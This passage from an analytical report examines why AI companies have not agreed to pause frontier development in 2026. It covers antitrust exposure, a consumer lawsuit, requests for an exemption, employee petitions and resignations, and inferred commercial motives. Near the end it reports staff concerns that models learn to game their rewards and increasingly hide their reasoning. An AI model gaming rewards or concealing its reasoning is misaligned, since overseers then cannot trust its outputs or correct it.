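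If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to train more capable models before next June, a subscriber could sue them for depriving her of a better product. If the court applied the per se rule, it wouldn't matter that the pause had made everyone safer.

The companies might lose under the rule of reason too. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to. Felstead also points out that a plaintiff would use the parts of a pact that make it work, such as firm commitments, notifications and checks, to prove that it existed.

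The risk depends heavily on what the companies do:

| Action | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company says governments should halt AI everywhere | Very low | It has agreed nothing with a rival |
| Each company decides for itself to pause | Low | There is no agreement |
| All hire the same auditor and pause when any model fails | Moderate | One company's failed test holds back another's product |
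| Companies sign a pact to pause together | High | Competitors have agreed to limit output |
| A law orders every company to stop | Very low | Obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

Antitrust law is therefore a good reason for companies not to sign a pact with rivals, but it gives them little reason not to endorse a halt that governments would impose. They can even campaign for one together, since the Supreme Court held in *Noerr* (1961) that the Sherman Act doesn't stop competitors from jointly lobbying for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

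A conditional promise to rivals is riskier. About a week after Amodei's September essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the complaint relied on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Agreeing with a rival's essay is far from signing a pact, but the case gives company lawyers a reason to dislike statements such as "we will stop if you will".

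Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development, as Miller (2026) explains in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. With one, companies could compare their training plans, agree on a limit and check that the others kept to it without fear of lawsuits. A waiver wouldn't force anyone to slow down, and Meta could stay out. But if federal agencies only issued guidance or promised not to prosecute, states and customers could still sue, so full protection would need an act of Congress. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

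Officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that combining one with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The acting head of antitrust at the Justice Department offered to meet any lab with a concern, and one of his predecessors said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. That is reassuring for companies that want to warn each other about security flaws, since the agencies' 2014 guidance on cyber threats covers such warnings. But as Mondaq notes, the guidance doesn't settle whether companies may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. Their legal worry seems reasonable, though Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

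Antitrust law helps explain why companies haven't made a pact, but it isn't the main obstacle. If it were, companies that wanted a worldwide halt would have asked governments to order one. They have instead asked for testing rules, a waiver and, in Amodei's case, legal speed limits.

### Angry officials, and waiting for others

The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and the export controls on its models gave the company good reason to worry about the US government in 2026. It still made its statement on pausing in June, and Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Fortune suggested that the employees' July letter may have been vague because its organisers knew about the government's restrictions. Zvi's simpler explanation is that cautious wording attracted more signatures.

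Fear of officials may still discourage companies from endorsing a halt, which would conflict with Trump's wish to stay ahead of China much more directly than pacing does. His tone softened in late November, when he talked of joint guardrails with Xi. If companies held back because of hostility in Washington, they can be expected to start saying more now.

Fear of falling behind is a good explanation of why no company paused alone, but it doesn't explain why so few have endorsed a pause for everyone. Six months after the 2023 letter, its organiser Max Tegmark said that executives hadn't paused because they were locked in a "race to the bottom", according to The Guardian (2023). But a company can say it would like everyone to stop without losing ground in that race.

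Endorsements may have been rare because nobody wanted to speak first. Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed versions of Amodei's plan within hours of his September essay. Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, so he may have been ready to speak before Amodei did. The same incidents had also alarmed several companies at once. Even so, the quick response suggests that developers find it easier to endorse such a plan after another developer has done so.

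Waiting for another developer to go first is a much weaker explanation for the lack of support for a halt. Hassabis went first in January, and Anthropic published its conditions in June, but neither statement prompted nearly as much agreement as there was in September.

### What employees say

The July petition said society "may need the option to buy time". That is more cautious than the description in AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), which presented the petition as a call for the US government to support a coordinated slowdown.

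Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories came from nearly a dozen companies. The number of signatories later reached 1,324. Willison lists Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, among them. Some wanted to go further than the petition. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no single developer was willing to stop alone and that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".

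The share of staff who signed is not a substitute for a survey, because the organisers seem to have focused on senior people and nobody knows why the rest didn't sign. The 2023 survey that Alaga and Schuett cite is also of little help, because it had only 51 respondents and asked about a conditional pause rather than a worldwide halt.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, went further than the petition. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. He thought many OpenAI staff hadn't grasped what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but felt compelled to race because they thought someone less careful would otherwise get there first.

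Coxon worked at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. So he had little to gain from promoting the company, but he also had limited experience of how it makes decisions. He told Axios he hadn't seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

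AI companies attract people who want to build AI, and Coxon's departure is what you would expect if those who change their minds leave. Hubinger's reply is harder to explain this way, because he agreed with the warning and stayed.

By November some insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to stop training altogether, while others thought the problems with the models were fixable. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Many employees doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. They worried that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their rewards, and that the models increasingly hide their reasoning.

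The report shows that opinion inside these companies is more varied than their leaders' public statements. However, staff who want their own company to stop may not want a worldwide halt, and anonymous sources who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, but neither went as far as the staff who wanted to stop.

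### Motives that outsiders infer

Leaders say they prefer pacing because a halt is impractical, unnecessary or harmful. Outsiders often suspect other reasons. After Anthropic's June statement, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled an old accusation that the company uses "doom marketing", advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* attributes OpenAI's delay to wanting to see how the market received Anthropic.

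Most of the evidence for these motives is the timing of leaders' statements, which is especially weak evidence here. Between June and November 2026 there was nearly always a recent AI accident and an approaching share sale, so almost anything a leader said would have come soon after one and shortly before the other. Alberto also points out that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it, which counts against a purely commercial explanation.

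Coxon offers more direct evidence that public and private views differ. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. He is one witness, he didn't name them, and he described fear of AI rather than support for a halt.

The antitrust lawsuit could eventually produce better evidence of developers' reasons. If a judge lets it go ahead, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages about slowing down. Those messages might show whether executives who publicly called a halt impractical were privately more worried about customers, investors or the law.
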